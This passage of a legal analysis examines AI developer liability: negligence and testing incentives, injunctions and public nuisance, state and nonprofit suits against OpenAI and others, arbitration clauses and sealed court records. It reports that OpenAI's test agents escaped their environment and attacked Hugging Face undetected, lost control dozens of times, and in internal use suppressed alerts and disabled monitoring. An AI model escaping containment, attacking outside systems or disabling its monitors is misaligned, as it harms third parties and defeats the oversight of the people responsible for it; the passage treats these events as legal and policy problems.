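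The main reply to Ramakrishnan's argument is that failing to test can itself be negligent. Suppose a new model has a 10 percent chance of containing a hidden flaw, and an unfixed flaw has a 20 percent chance of causing $1 billion of harm. The expected harm from releasing the model untested is $20 million. A test costing $2 million would find the flaw, and fixing it would cost $100 million, so testing and any repair would cost $12 million on average. If the victims of an untested model have a 30 percent chance of winning in court, the developer's expected liability is $6 million, so it skips the test. It runs the test if their chance is above 60 percent. At 80 percent, for example, its expected liability is $16 million.

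A plaintiff is more likely to reach 60 percent when the danger is familiar. If most developers test whether their models help people make biological weapons, an expert can tell the jury which test a careless company skipped and what that test would probably have found. If nobody has studied the danger, the expert cannot name the missing test. The reply is therefore convincing for routine testing but much weaker for the exploratory research that Ramakrishnan worries about most.

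*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) argues that thorough safety records reduce a responsible developer's liability. It cites nuclear security research in which judges, attorneys and insurers confirmed that good documentation can lower a company's exposure and make insurance and financing easier to get. OpenAI uses records this way in its defense in the Raine case, but it says those records show that GPT-4o passed its tests. Records would help a company much less if it had released a model that failed. AI developers also have more freedom than closely regulated nuclear operators to choose what they write down.

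Replacing negligence with strict liability would not solve the problem. Plaintiffs would still have to prove that the model caused the harm, so evidence of causation would add even more to the developer's expected liability. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a company deciding whether to publish a model's weights. Publishing them makes misuse more likely, but also harder to trace because the company has no logs of it. Under a negligence rule, the company at least has to consider that a jury may find it careless to publish the weights.

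A developer can also reduce its expected liability without making anything safer. Its contracts can limit what business customers recover, or require them to pay claims from their own users. If a hospital accepts such terms and the model gives dangerous advice, the hospital may bear the loss even though it cannot retrain the model. The hospital can still supervise the model more closely or buy another one, so some incentive for care remains. Contracts do not bind people who never agreed to them, but the developer could lobby for legal immunity from their claims too.

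The incentives can become even worse after a disaster. A developer that has caused more harm than it can pay for may have several years before judgment, and its best chance of survival could be to earn an enormous amount in that time. It might rush out a more powerful model, since a second disaster would cost it little more if the first will bankrupt it anyway. Ramakrishnan suggests that negligence liability could reduce this risk-taking, because reckless behavior before the trial might turn the jury against the company.

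Ramakrishnan proposes several ways for legislatures to penalize developers that fail to investigate risks. A developer that injures someone could owe extra damages if it had not taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm, or had not hired independent experts to look for risks of that kind. After a catastrophe, its officers and directors could be personally liable for failing to hire such experts. The studies of directors give some reason to think they would take personal liability seriously if insurance did not cover it. But these penalties would apply only after a successful lawsuit, so Ramakrishnan concludes that the law must also require developers to investigate risks in advance and have independent parties check their work. In a 2024 article for *The Wall Street Journal*, Ramakrishnan said detailed AI regulation might be premature and recommended relying on tort law instead,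 but now thinks that highly dangerous capabilities are emerging.

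## Court orders before harm: injunctions and public nuisance

An injunction can stop a dangerous practice before it injures anyone, unlike the penalties Ramakrishnan proposes. Judges are cautious about granting injunctions because a mistaken one can seriously harm an innocent defendant.

### The tests for a preliminary injunction

The federal test comes from *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008). Environmental groups had sued the US Navy because its sonar exercises off southern California could injure whales and other marine mammals, and lower courts had restricted the exercises while the case continued. The Supreme Court removed the restrictions that the Navy had challenged. A plaintiff who wants a preliminary injunction must show four things:

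- it is likely to win the case;
- without the order, it is likely to suffer irreparable harm, meaning harm that money cannot make good;
- the balance of hardships between the two sides favors it;
- the order would be in the public interest.

The Supreme Court held that the lower courts had been too lenient in accepting a "possibility" of irreparable harm. It also deferred to naval officers who said crews needed realistic training. A developer that supplies the military could make a similar argument about national security.

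California judges weigh two factors: how likely the plaintiff is to win at trial, and how the harm to the plaintiff without an order compares with the harm to the defendant under one. A strong showing on one factor can make up for a weaker showing on the other.

Government plaintiffs can get injunctions more easily under *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), a dispute over which hazardous wastes a company could accept at its disposal site. If a statute or ordinance expressly authorizes injunctions and the government will probably win, the judge presumes that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. If the defendant shows that the order would cause it grave or irreparable harm, the presumption disappears and the judge compares the actual harms. A frontier developer could probably show such harm from an order halting its training, since rivals would overtake it, but it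 would have more trouble showing it from an order to accept an outside monitor.

California's case against Uber and Lyft shows that such an order can come quickly but easily fail. The state and three cities sued in May 2020, claiming that the companies wrongly treated drivers as independent contractors. A judge granted a preliminary injunction in August, after about a tenth of the median time a federal case takes to reach trial. The injunction never took effect. An appeals court suspended it ten days after the judge granted it and upheld it in October, but in November voters approved a ballot measure exempting the companies.

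### Why speculative catastrophe fits badly

In *American Hospital Supply v. Hospital Products* (1986), Judge Richard Posner expressed the decision as a formula similar to Hand's. A judge should grant a preliminary injunction if

P × Hₚ > (1 − P) × H_d

P is the probability that the plaintiff will win at trial, Hₚ is the harm to the plaintiff if the judge refuses the order, and H_d is the harm to the defendant if the judge grants it.

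Suppose a model in training has a 1 percent chance per year of causing a $1 trillion loss, and a state asks a judge to halt the training for six months. Refusing exposes the public to an expected loss of $5 billion. If the halt would cost the developer $3 billion and the state has a 40 percent chance of winning, the expected harm is $2 billion from wrongly refusing the order and $1.8 billion from wrongly granting it, so the judge should grant it. Under *Winter*, the judge would probably refuse. The loss would be irreparable, since no developer could pay $1 trillion, but a 0.5 percent chance of disaster in six months is not "likely."

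Federal courts also require standing, which means a plaintiff must have a concrete injury, actual or imminent, that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a surveillance law because they feared the government would intercept their calls. The Supreme Court held that a threatened injury must be "certainly impending," and that plaintiffs could not create standing by spending money to avoid a hypothetical harm.

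In 2008, two men sued in federal court in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because they feared it would destroy the Earth. A federal appeals court rejected the case in 2010, holding that a speculative fear of future harm is not an injury and noting that the US government did not control the European laboratory that had built the machine. Physicists had studied the danger and found none, whereas several heads of AI companies have said that their technology could be catastrophic. A suit against an AI developer would therefore be stronger on the facts, but warnings that give no date would still not show that the harm is imminent.

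Plaintiffs in the recent suits over frontier AI have avoided federal standing rules by filing in state court. California's Unfair Competition Law covers any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice, and a judge can enjoin a company that only "proposes" to engage in one. The attorney general can sue under the law without having suffered any injury.

Courts can also stop a threatened nuisance. In *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981), an Illinois village wanted to close a hazardous-waste landfill above an abandoned coal mine. Experts testified that the ground could sink and release the chemicals. The state's highest court upheld an order to close the site and remove the waste, although the disaster had not happened. One judge wrote in a concurring opinion that the more severe the possible harm, the less probable it should have to be for a court to act. That approach would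 suit catastrophic AI risk well, but AI cases often lack experts who can explain, step by step, how the accident would occur, as the village's experts could.

### Public nuisance in the courts

A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares, such as the use of a road or clean water. A government can sue to end one without waiting for individual victims, and a court can order abatement, which means the defendant must remove the danger or pay for its removal. Governments have tried to extend the doctrine from blocked roads to whole industries, with mixed results.

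California's largest success took 19 years. Santa Clara County sued lead paint manufacturers in 2000, and other cities and counties joined. In *People v. ConAgra*, a judge ordered three companies in 2014 to pay $1.15 billion into a fund for removing lead hazards from homes. An appeals court upheld liability in 2017 because the companies or their predecessors had promoted lead paint for home interiors knowing it was dangerous. The court limited the order to homes built before 1951, which reduced the fund to about $409 million. The companies settled for $305 million in 2019. The money could still protect children who had not yet swallowed any paint, but the United States had banned lead paint in homes in 1978, so most of the harm had already happened.

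Oklahoma's highest court took a narrower view in 2021, when it reversed a trial judge's order that Johnson & Johnson pay $465 million toward ending the state's opioid crisis. The court held that public nuisance did not cover the marketing and sale of lawful products. It reasoned that a manufacturer does not control how people use a drug after buying it, and that the state's theory would make sellers of many ordinary products liable without a clear limit.

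Climate suits are the closest parallel to what plaintiffs now want from AI developers, because some of those suits asked courts to limit future conduct. In *American Electric Power v. Connecticut* (2011), several states wanted a federal judge to cap five power companies' carbon dioxide emissions and lower the cap each year. The Supreme Court unanimously refused because Congress had given that task to the Environmental Protection Agency, which also had scientific and technical resources that judges lacked. Local governments then turned to state law and asked mostly for money. A federal appeals court dismissed New York City's case in 2021, while Hawaii's highest court let Honolulu's go ahead in 2023.

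### *People v. OpenAI*

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court over the intrusion that Ramakrishnan mentions. In July, OpenAI was testing experimental models when AI agents running on them left the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days. OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later.

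The lawsuit came less than four months after OpenAI disclosed the incident on July 21. Megan Garcia took about twice as long to sue after her son's death. The state had already opened an investigation, and it served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026).

OpenAI acknowledges the attack. California and OpenAI disagree mainly about whether the company was at fault and how open it has been since. The table compares California's complaint with OpenAI statements reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) and *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).

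| Subject | What California alleges | What OpenAI says |
|---|---|---|
| The attack | It was foreseeable, because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous without proper oversight | It was an "unprecedented" incident |
| Earlier warnings | OpenAI missed or ignored signs, in the weeks before, that agents had escaped | It has since strengthened safeguards and published technical and independent reports |
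| Other incidents | OpenAI admitted to the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing | Most cases were of low severity, with little or no impact |
| The subpoenas | OpenAI supplied public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages | It has been transparent and responsive |
| Safety promises | They misled customers and the public | Every major AI lab has identified the same challenge, and the suit singles out OpenAI |

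No court has made a finding on any of these allegations. The figure of 80 is especially hard to interpret without the incident records, because a "loss of control" could mean anything from a harmless detour to a serious attack. If the allegation about the subpoenas is true, the state could not get those records by asking, and discovery might be its best way to obtain them.

California argues under the Unfair Competition Law that OpenAI's practices were unlawful and that its assurances about monitoring and secure testing were misleading. It also argues under nuisance law that the tests endanger the public at large. The nuisance claim avoids the main weakness of Oklahoma's opioid case, because California objects to tests that OpenAI ran itself and controlled, or should have controlled, rather than to a product that buyers used elsewhere.

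Showing an interference with a *public* right will be harder, because a break-in at one company is mostly a wrong to that company. The state replies that a future loss of control could affect any product or service that depends on a computer or an internet connection. It also points to similar attacks that OpenAI and others have identified since the Hugging Face incident, including some on foreign government databases of health information. These attacks make the threat less speculative than the black hole feared in the Hawaii case, although they show repeated intrusions rather than an imminent catastrophe.

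California wants the court to order changes in OpenAI's practices, impose civil penalties and, as Boone reports, make the company give up profits from the practices the state considers dangerous. Penalties under the Unfair Competition Law can reach $2,500 per violation. If a judge counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations, the maximum would be $200,000, a trivial amount for OpenAI. But judges can count violations in other ways. In a California case about pelvic mesh implants, the courts counted individual misleading communications, and Johnson & Johnson had to pay $302 million. The claims about misleading statements could therefore cost OpenAI far more than the claims about the attack.

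The case has just begun. As of November 17, Bot Mutiny had found no report of a ruling or of a response by OpenAI in court. California asked for an injunction in its complaint, but accounts of the filing mention no separate motion for a preliminary injunction. Unless the state files such a motion, OpenAI can keep testing as before until a trial or a settlement.

### The other state suits

Florida has gone further than California in asking for quick action. In June 2026 it sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, claiming that they had concealed serious risks while marketing ChatGPT to the public, including children. The state seeks damages and an end to these practices, according to the Florida Attorney General's Office in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. The case went to federal court, and the dispute over which court should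 hear it took up much of the summer. In September a federal judge sent it back to state court, as Dickerson (2026) reports in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*.

On September 28, Florida asked the state court in Highlands County for a temporary injunction against OpenAI. The order would stop the company from building new models without independent guardrails and keep minors off ChatGPT, according to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026). The state argues that OpenAI cannot properly regulate its own technology (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*). The motion was still pending on November 13.

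OpenAI had meanwhile paused the training of its most capable models. *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI* (Downing, 2026) reports that OpenAI says it did so a week before it was asked about Florida's motion. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) relays a statement that the pause followed Florida's filing, and adds that OpenAI would not resume until it had further safeguards. The accounts are compatible if that filing was the June lawsuit rather than the motion, but neither shows that litigation caused the pause. OpenAI had also just suffered an embarrassing attack and faced several investigations. A voluntary pause may make a judge less willing to issue an urgent order, although OpenAI could resume training whenever it decided its safeguards were good enough.

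Eight more states sued on October 14: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They share lawyers and large parts of their complaints but filed in their own courts. Bernard and Hendrix explain that the states mainly accuse OpenAI of calling its products safe when they were harmful, and also bring a charge about children's data. Several passages in the complaints deal with agents that commit computer crimes, and Iowa makes a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

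The kind of claim affects how much an order could change. OpenAI could satisfy an order against misleading advertising by rewriting its advertisements, without changing the model. An order against an unfair practice could extend to the product's design or testing. Florida's motion is the clearest request for control over development and who may use the product, and California's nuisance claim also directly concerns development. Among the October suits, Iowa's claim about agents is the closest to the Florida and California filings.

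Product changes may also make the evidence in these cases outdated. Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that the states' examples may all predate August, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. The states doubt that it is any safer. A judge considering an order on product design would first have to find out how the current version behaves.

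### The nonprofits' request for a freeze

Four nonprofits made the broadest request on November 12, when they sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. They want a judge to stop all five from developing or deploying new models, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). The practices they call unlawful include developing superintelligence and letting AI systems improve themselves.

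Much of the plaintiffs' evidence consists of the developers' own warnings. The *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed by Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI, cites Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of about a 25 percent chance of AI's future going "really, really badly." It also cites the warning in Anthropic's prospectus of losses that could exceed what the whole insurance industry can cover. Florida has used OpenAI's warnings in the same way. Using these warnings as evidence gives executives a reason to be less frank about risks in the future.

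Private plaintiffs face obstacles that attorneys general do not. Under the Unfair Competition Law they must have lost money or property, and the nonprofits say they meet this test because they had to divert resources from other work. California's highest court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), so the nonprofits may well have standing. A bigger obstacle could be the bond that private plaintiffs, unlike governments, normally have to post when they win a preliminary injunction in California. The bond covers the defendant's losses if the order turns out to be wrong, and for a freeze on five frontier developers those losses could run to billions of dollars.

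None of these suits had produced an interim order by mid-November. Courts have issued urgent orders to OpenAI for other reasons. In May 2025, for example, a federal magistrate judge in a copyright case ordered it to preserve chat logs that it would otherwise have deleted.

The best example of fast intervention on safety comes from Italy's data protection authority, which in March 2023 ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data immediately, partly because ChatGPT did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked the service in Italy and restored it about four weeks later with an age check and new privacy controls. The regulator could act before hearing OpenAI's objections, and it asked for changes that OpenAI already knew how to make.

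### What an order could require

An injunction has to be specific enough for the defendant to know what would violate it. A judge could order OpenAI to adopt or stop a particular practice and specify how to check compliance, but an order to "develop AI safely" would be too vague to be useful. The table gives three possible orders.

| Order | How someone could verify it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
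| Monitor agents continuously during tests | Unannounced inspections, with access to logs and engineers | Monitoring can miss behavior or fail |
| Have outsiders test each model before release | A confidential report to the court | The model may do harm during training or internal testing |
| Stop training runs above a certain amount of computing power | Records of computing and electricity use | Rivals continue, and the company can split or shrink its runs |

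The monitoring order best matches California's complaint, because OpenAI allegedly did not notice the attack while it was happening. The outside test would come too late for that kind of accident. A halt would prevent accidents from the covered training runs while it lasted, but an injunction generally binds only the parties to the case and people acting with them. If a judge stopped OpenAI alone, its customers and staff could go to competitors with similar problems. The nonprofits presumably sued five companies at once for this reason, but no American judge could halt training by a developer in China.

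The form of an order also affects whether it stays in force during an appeal. In California, an appeal generally suspends an injunction that requires a company to take new action, but not one that only forbids something. If a court ordered OpenAI to install a monitoring system, the company might therefore be able to delay doing so for a year or more by appealing. A ban on certain training would remain in force unless a court suspended it, so the state could enforce the ban sooner than the monitoring requirement, even though the ban is more drastic.

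After issuing an order, a judge can appoint an outside expert to inspect the company and report on whether it complies, and can punish violations as contempt of court. California's attorney general is also hiring in-house experts for an AI oversight program, according to The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*. But inspectors who rely on a company's logs could miss the worst incidents. Boone reports that OpenAI disclosed in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

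A case about app stores shows that a court can take years to discover that a company is evading its order. In 2021, a federal judge used the Unfair Competition Law to order Apple to let app developers direct customers to other ways of paying. Appeals kept the order from taking effect until January 2024. In April 2025, after internal documents showed how Apple had planned its response, the judge found that the company had willfully violated the order. This finding came more than three and a half years after the order was issued, even though anyone with an iPhone could partly check whether Apple was complying.

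### Objections to court control

Developers will argue that judges are not competent to supervise AI research. The Supreme Court's reasoning about power companies supports them, since one judge hearing one case cannot study an industry the way an expert agency can. In that case, however, Congress had already given an agency the job of regulating. Congress has not yet regulated frontier AI development, so dismissing the states' lawsuits would leave the decision with the developers. Judges can also limit themselves to modest orders. Ordering OpenAI to do the monitoring it told the public it was already doing takes much less expertise than deciding how to train a model.

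The free-speech objection depends on what a judge forbids. American courts are extremely reluctant to stop publication in advance, even when the danger is grave. In 1979, a federal judge barred the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, reasoning that a mistake could contribute to nuclear annihilation. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper had published similar information. A ban on publishing a model's weights could face the same constitutional challenge, and it would become just as pointless once another company published similar weights. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* suggests that OpenAI has also relied on the First Amendment in private litigation. That defense has little relevance to the Hugging Face case, because breaking into another company's computers is not protected speech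 and an order to contain experiments would not prevent OpenAI from publishing anything.

OpenAI can also object that ten states should not run a national industry. If all ten suits succeed, OpenAI could receive conflicting orders. For example, one judge could approve an outside tester that another rejects. California has the strongest claim to regulate how OpenAI develops models, because the company is based there. Florida can more easily justify keeping its own minors off ChatGPT than controlling experiments in California. Congress could settle the matter by preempting state law, but Bonta opposes giving Congress exclusive authority because of its past gridlock on data protection and AI.

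## What settlements, arbitration and sealed records hide

If California wins its case, the court's order will bind only OpenAI. Other developers can still learn from the case if they find out what went wrong, which precaution would have prevented it and how much the mistake cost. A lawsuit can produce all of this information, but the two sides often keep much of it confidential.

| What a case produces | What outsiders could learn | How they lose it |
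|---|---|---|
| The complaint | What happened, in the plaintiff's account | The plaintiff has to use private arbitration |
| Internal documents and testimony | What the company knew and which precautions it rejected | A protective order |
| Evidence filed with motions | How strong each side's case is | A sealing order |
| Rulings and verdicts | What courts consider careless or defective | The parties settle first |
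| Money paid | What the mistake cost | The settlement is confidential |

The complaint is the document in a lawsuit most likely to become public. Bernard and Hendrix posted all 13 complaints filed against OpenAI on October 13 and 14, 2026, so engineers at rival companies can read what its products allegedly did. But a complaint gives only the plaintiff's account, usually written before discovery. The documents that could confirm or refute it come later and are much harder for outsiders to get.

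### Settlements

Van der Merwe and colleagues write that the parties settle the vast majority of viable tort claims before judgment, which slows the development of new tort law. The settlement rate for all civil cases is lower because courts dismiss many weak ones. Theodore Eisenberg and Charlotte Lanvers estimated in 2009 that about two-thirds of the civil cases they studied in two federal districts had settled.

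A settlement leaves the main legal question unanswered. Because *Garcia* settled, other plaintiffs can cite Judge Conway's early ruling but no verdict, and they don't know how much the families received.

When settlement amounts are secret, other companies cannot use them to judge whether a safety measure is worth its cost. Suppose a developer could spend $30 million on an age-verification system that would prevent ten similar lawsuits. The system would save $10 million if such cases settle for $1 million each and $100 million if they settle for $10 million each, so the developer has a financial reason to buy it only in the second case. Regulators also cannot tell whether the payments were large enough to deter anyone, and insurers lose data that they need to set premiums.

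Some people do know the settlement amounts. Law firms that bring many similar cases remember what a defendant paid last time, and insurers have records of the settlements they pay for. Public companies must also disclose large legal losses to investors, but a company with Anthropic's revenue could probably pay $20 million without mentioning it separately in its accounts.

Plaintiffs often agree to secrecy because the company will pay for it. Suppose a family's claim is worth $5 million, but publishing an internal memo would lead 20 more families to sue and win $2 million each. The company would pay up to $40 million extra to keep the memo secret. A family that wants to warn others would have to turn that money down, and its lawyer would earn less too, since the fee is usually a percentage of the settlement.

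### Arbitration clauses in AI companies' terms

In arbitration, a private arbitrator decides the dispute instead of a judge or jury. The hearing is usually closed, and even the complaint may never become public. The decision sets no precedent, and the loser has very limited rights to appeal.

AI companies differ in whether they require arbitration. The table compares OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), xAI's *Terms of Service* and a summary of Character.AI's terms by the website Terms.Law.

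| Company | Where disputes go | Class actions | Opting out of arbitration |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Arbitration, except small claims and a few others | Waived | Within 30 days |
| Anthropic | Courts in San Francisco | No waiver | Not needed |
| xAI | Texas courts, or arbitration if that clause is unenforceable | Waived | Within 30 days under its 2025 terms |
| Character.AI | Arbitration | Waived | Within 30 days |

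The opt-out probably protects few people, because a new user would have to foresee a serious injury and opt out within a month of opening an account. OpenAI and Anthropic also limit their liability to $100 or the user's recent payments, whichever is greater. These limits apply only as far as the law allows, and courts are often unwilling to enforce them when someone has died or been seriously injured. OpenAI has separate terms for Europe, where consumer law generally treats compulsory arbitration as unfair.

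### Who has to arbitrate

An arbitration clause binds users only if they had reasonable notice of the terms and did something to accept them. *Are Your Terms of Use Enforceable?*, an article by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, explains that courts are most willing to enforce terms when users had to click "I agree" and least willing when they only used the website. ChatGPT's homepage had a notice that anyone who sends a message agrees to the terms. The firm doubts that this is enough, since a user can send a message without reading the notice.

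xAI has already lost on this point. In October 2026, a federal judge refused to send a customer's lawsuit over subscription renewals to arbitration, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Force SuperGrok Arbitration* (2026). The notice was at the bottom of the sign-up page, below the buttons, and the customer had no reason to keep reading after choosing one. Another judge had reached the same conclusion about the same page in August, when xAI tried to move a privacy case to Texas. These rulings help people who have already signed up, but xAI could avoid the problem with future users by adding a checkbox.

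Minors can generally cancel contracts they make, but a company may still insist on arbitration. In *Testimony of A.F.* (2025), an East Texas mother told a Senate subcommittee about her lawsuit over Character.AI's messages to her autistic teenage son. She said the company made clear that the alternative to arbitration was years of appeals. According to her, it forced the family into arbitration under terms that her son had supposedly accepted at 15 and that limited its liability to $100, then refused to take part.

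A company can credibly threaten to appeal even when its arbitration clause is weak, because an appeal can delay the case by a year or more. Federal law lets a company appeal immediately if a judge refuses to order arbitration, and the Supreme Court held in *Coinbase v. Bielski* (2023) that a federal trial court must pause the case during the appeal. California ended the automatic pause in its own courts in 2024, which should help the families suing OpenAI there.

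States differ on whether a dead user's relatives have to arbitrate a wrongful-death claim. The Texas Supreme Court held in 2009 that a worker's arbitration agreement bound his family, because their claim depended on the one he would have had. A Pennsylvania appeals court held in 2013 that relatives have a claim of their own and do not have to arbitrate it.

People who never used the product generally don't have to arbitrate. The heirs of an 83-year-old Connecticut woman sued OpenAI and Microsoft after her son, a ChatGPT user, killed her and himself (Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay, *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over ‘paranoid delusions’*, 2025). Her son's use of ChatGPT did not mean that she had accepted its terms. The same would be true of most people whose computers were damaged by a worm. Arbitration therefore hides less about large accidents than about injuries to users,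 which are more likely to come first and could serve as warnings.

### Mass arbitration

Arbitration used to be a cheap way for companies to avoid class actions, because few people bothered to bring small claims alone. Then law firms began filing thousands of individual demands at once. The company usually pays most of the fees for each demand, so the fees alone can be very large. In 2020, a federal judge ordered the delivery company DoorDash to arbitrate individually with 5,010 couriers. The fees were $1,900 per courier, or about $9.5 million in total. Amazon dropped its arbitration clause in 2021 after customers filed more than 75,000 demands over recordings by its Alexa devices.

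OpenAI's terms reduce this pressure. If the same or similar lawyers file at least 25 similar demands within 90 days, the arbitration company groups them into batches of up to 50, each with one arbitrator and one set of fees. Under these terms, the DoorDash couriers' demands would have formed 101 batches. At $1,900 per batch, the fees would have been about $192,000, or 2 percent of the original amount.

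Courts may not always enforce such arrangements. In 2024, a federal appeals court refused to enforce Ticketmaster's rules for mass arbitration, partly because decisions in a few cases could bind customers who had no chance to take part. OpenAI's rules may be easier to defend because each batch gets its own hearing.

California requires arbitration companies to publish basic data about consumer cases, including the business involved, who won and how much the arbitrator awarded. An engineer at another developer could learn from this data that OpenAI had lost a case, but not which safeguard had failed.

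### Protective orders and sealed evidence

Cases that stay in court can also become secret. A protective order forbids the parties to show outsiders documents and testimony from discovery, and a judge needs only "good cause" to issue one. A sealing order hides material that a party has filed with the court, such as evidence supporting a motion for summary judgment. Stanford Law School's *Sealing Order Reform* (2026) explains that sealing generally requires a "compelling" reason, because the public has a right to see what judges rely on. The judge is supposed to consider each document separately and hide no more than necessary.

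In practice, judges approve nearly all requests of both kinds. *Secrecy by Stipulation* (Engstrom, Engstrom and colleagues, 2024) analyzed the dockets of more than 2.2 million federal cases and estimated that judges granted 95 to 97 percent of joint requests for protective orders. More than half of the judges who had considered at least 25 such requests had never refused one.

*[Sealed Document]* (2026), by several of the same researchers, found that judges also granted about 90 percent of requests to seal. The rate could be high because parties ask only when they have a good reason, so the researchers read more than 600 orders. Half cited no legal standard, and most of the rest cited the wrong one, typically the weaker test for protective orders. Usually nobody had argued against sealing, and in about three-quarters of cases the other side had neither opposed the request nor formally joined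 it.

Much of the hidden material concerns safety. Reuters reporters examined 115 of the largest groups of product liability cases that federal courts had combined over 20 years. In 55 of them, judges had let parties seal information relevant to public health and safety (Claims Journal, 2019). Two of the reporters told Congress that judges gave no explanation in 85 percent of the cases with sealed safety information (*Testimony of Dan Levine and Lisa Girion*, 2019). They also said that hundreds of thousands of people died or were seriously injured after judges allowed such sealing in a handful of cases. That figure includes people harmed in the opioid crisis, and it does not show how many of these deaths and injuries disclosure would have prevented.

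### The General Motors ignition switch

Brooke Melton, a 29-year-old nurse, died in 2010 after her Chevrolet Cobalt stalled on a Georgia highway. The car's ignition switch could slip out of position during driving, shutting off the engine and disabling the airbags. Her parents sued General Motors, and their side discovered that some people at the company had long known about the defect and that GM had quietly put a better switch in newer Cobalts.

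The Meltons wanted to warn other drivers, but a protective order both sides had agreed to in December 2011 prevented them. The judge who issued it said litigation's role was not to regulate GM. In 2014, GM recalled about 2.6 million vehicles, and the defect was eventually linked to 124 deaths and 275 injuries. Kevin Vincent, a former chief counsel of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), said the agency could have acted sooner if it had seen the evidence.

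The Meltons' lawsuit uncovered what the regulator needed to know, but the protective order kept the regulator from finding out. Some of the 124 people died before the order, so nobody can say how many lives earlier disclosure would have saved. Without the lawsuit, however, the defect might have stayed hidden even longer.

### Sealed records in AI cases

Similar disputes have started in AI cases. In the Raine case, OpenAI told the court that ChatGPT had directed Adam Raine more than 100 times to seek help, and that a full reading of his chats showed it had not caused his death, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI filed the transcripts under seal because they were sensitive. The family's complaint quotes some of the most alarming messages. Outsiders have therefore seen only the parts of the conversations that each side chose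 to support its case. A safety engineer at another company would need the full transcripts to see when the safeguards worked and how they failed.

A.F. told the Senate that Character.AI was fighting to keep her family's lawsuit out of public view. The company may have had legitimate reasons, since the case involved a child's mental illness and sexual messages.

Confidentiality can also make it easier for a plaintiff to get evidence. In November 2025, a federal magistrate judge in a copyright case ordered OpenAI to give news organizations 20 million ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI objected that this would violate its users' privacy, but the judge decided that removing identifying details and an existing protective order would protect them sufficiently. Without the protective order, the judge might have allowed the plaintiffs to see much less.

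### Reasons for confidentiality

Privacy is an especially strong reason for secrecy in chatbot cases, because people tell chatbots about their illnesses, families and sex lives. Developers also have real trade secrets, such as their training methods. Al Cortese, a retired lobbyist for business defendants, told Reuters in *Why Big Business Can Count on Courts to Keep its Deadly Secrets* (2019) that secrecy also controls costs and prevents bad publicity. Controlling costs matters to victims too, because they would wait longer for compensation if a company had to argue over every page before handing it over. Preventing bad publicity is a much weaker reason, since reputational harm is part of what makes lawsuits a deterrent.

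Technical details can be more dangerous to publish in AI cases than in cases about cars. Explaining how an ignition switch fails does not help anyone cause a crash, but the prompts that made a model design a pathogen could help someone else do the same. The logs of OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face could likewise reveal weaknesses that other companies have not fixed. Such details should stay secret, at least until the weaknesses are fixed, but that does not justify sealing the whole record. A court could, for instance, publish when OpenAI's managers received warnings and give the dangerous logs only to regulators and security staff who need them.

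### What has been tried

Several states have passed "sunshine" laws that limit secrecy about public dangers. Florida's 1990 law forbids court orders that conceal a "public hazard" and makes private agreements to conceal one unenforceable. The rule on private agreements matters because parties rarely file their settlements in court, so a ban on sealing filed settlements would miss most confidential ones. Federal Judicial Center research, described in Reagan's *The Hunt for Sealed Settlement Agreements*, found sealed settlement agreements in fewer than one in 200 federal civil cases.

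Florida's law has a weakness when applied to AI, because it defines a public hazard as something that has caused injury and is likely to do so again. A model that escaped from a test without hurting anyone might not qualify, even if the escape revealed a much larger danger than an ordinary defective product poses.

Limited evidence suggests that sunshine laws do not make settlements less common, contrary to their opponents' predictions. The federal trial court in South Carolina generally stopped sealing settlements in 2002, and its chief judge later reported that trials had not increased. California restricted secrecy in sexual harassment and assault settlements starting in 2019, and researchers at Stanford found little sign that the law had stopped plaintiffs from filing or settling cases. These results do not show that greater openness prevents injuries.

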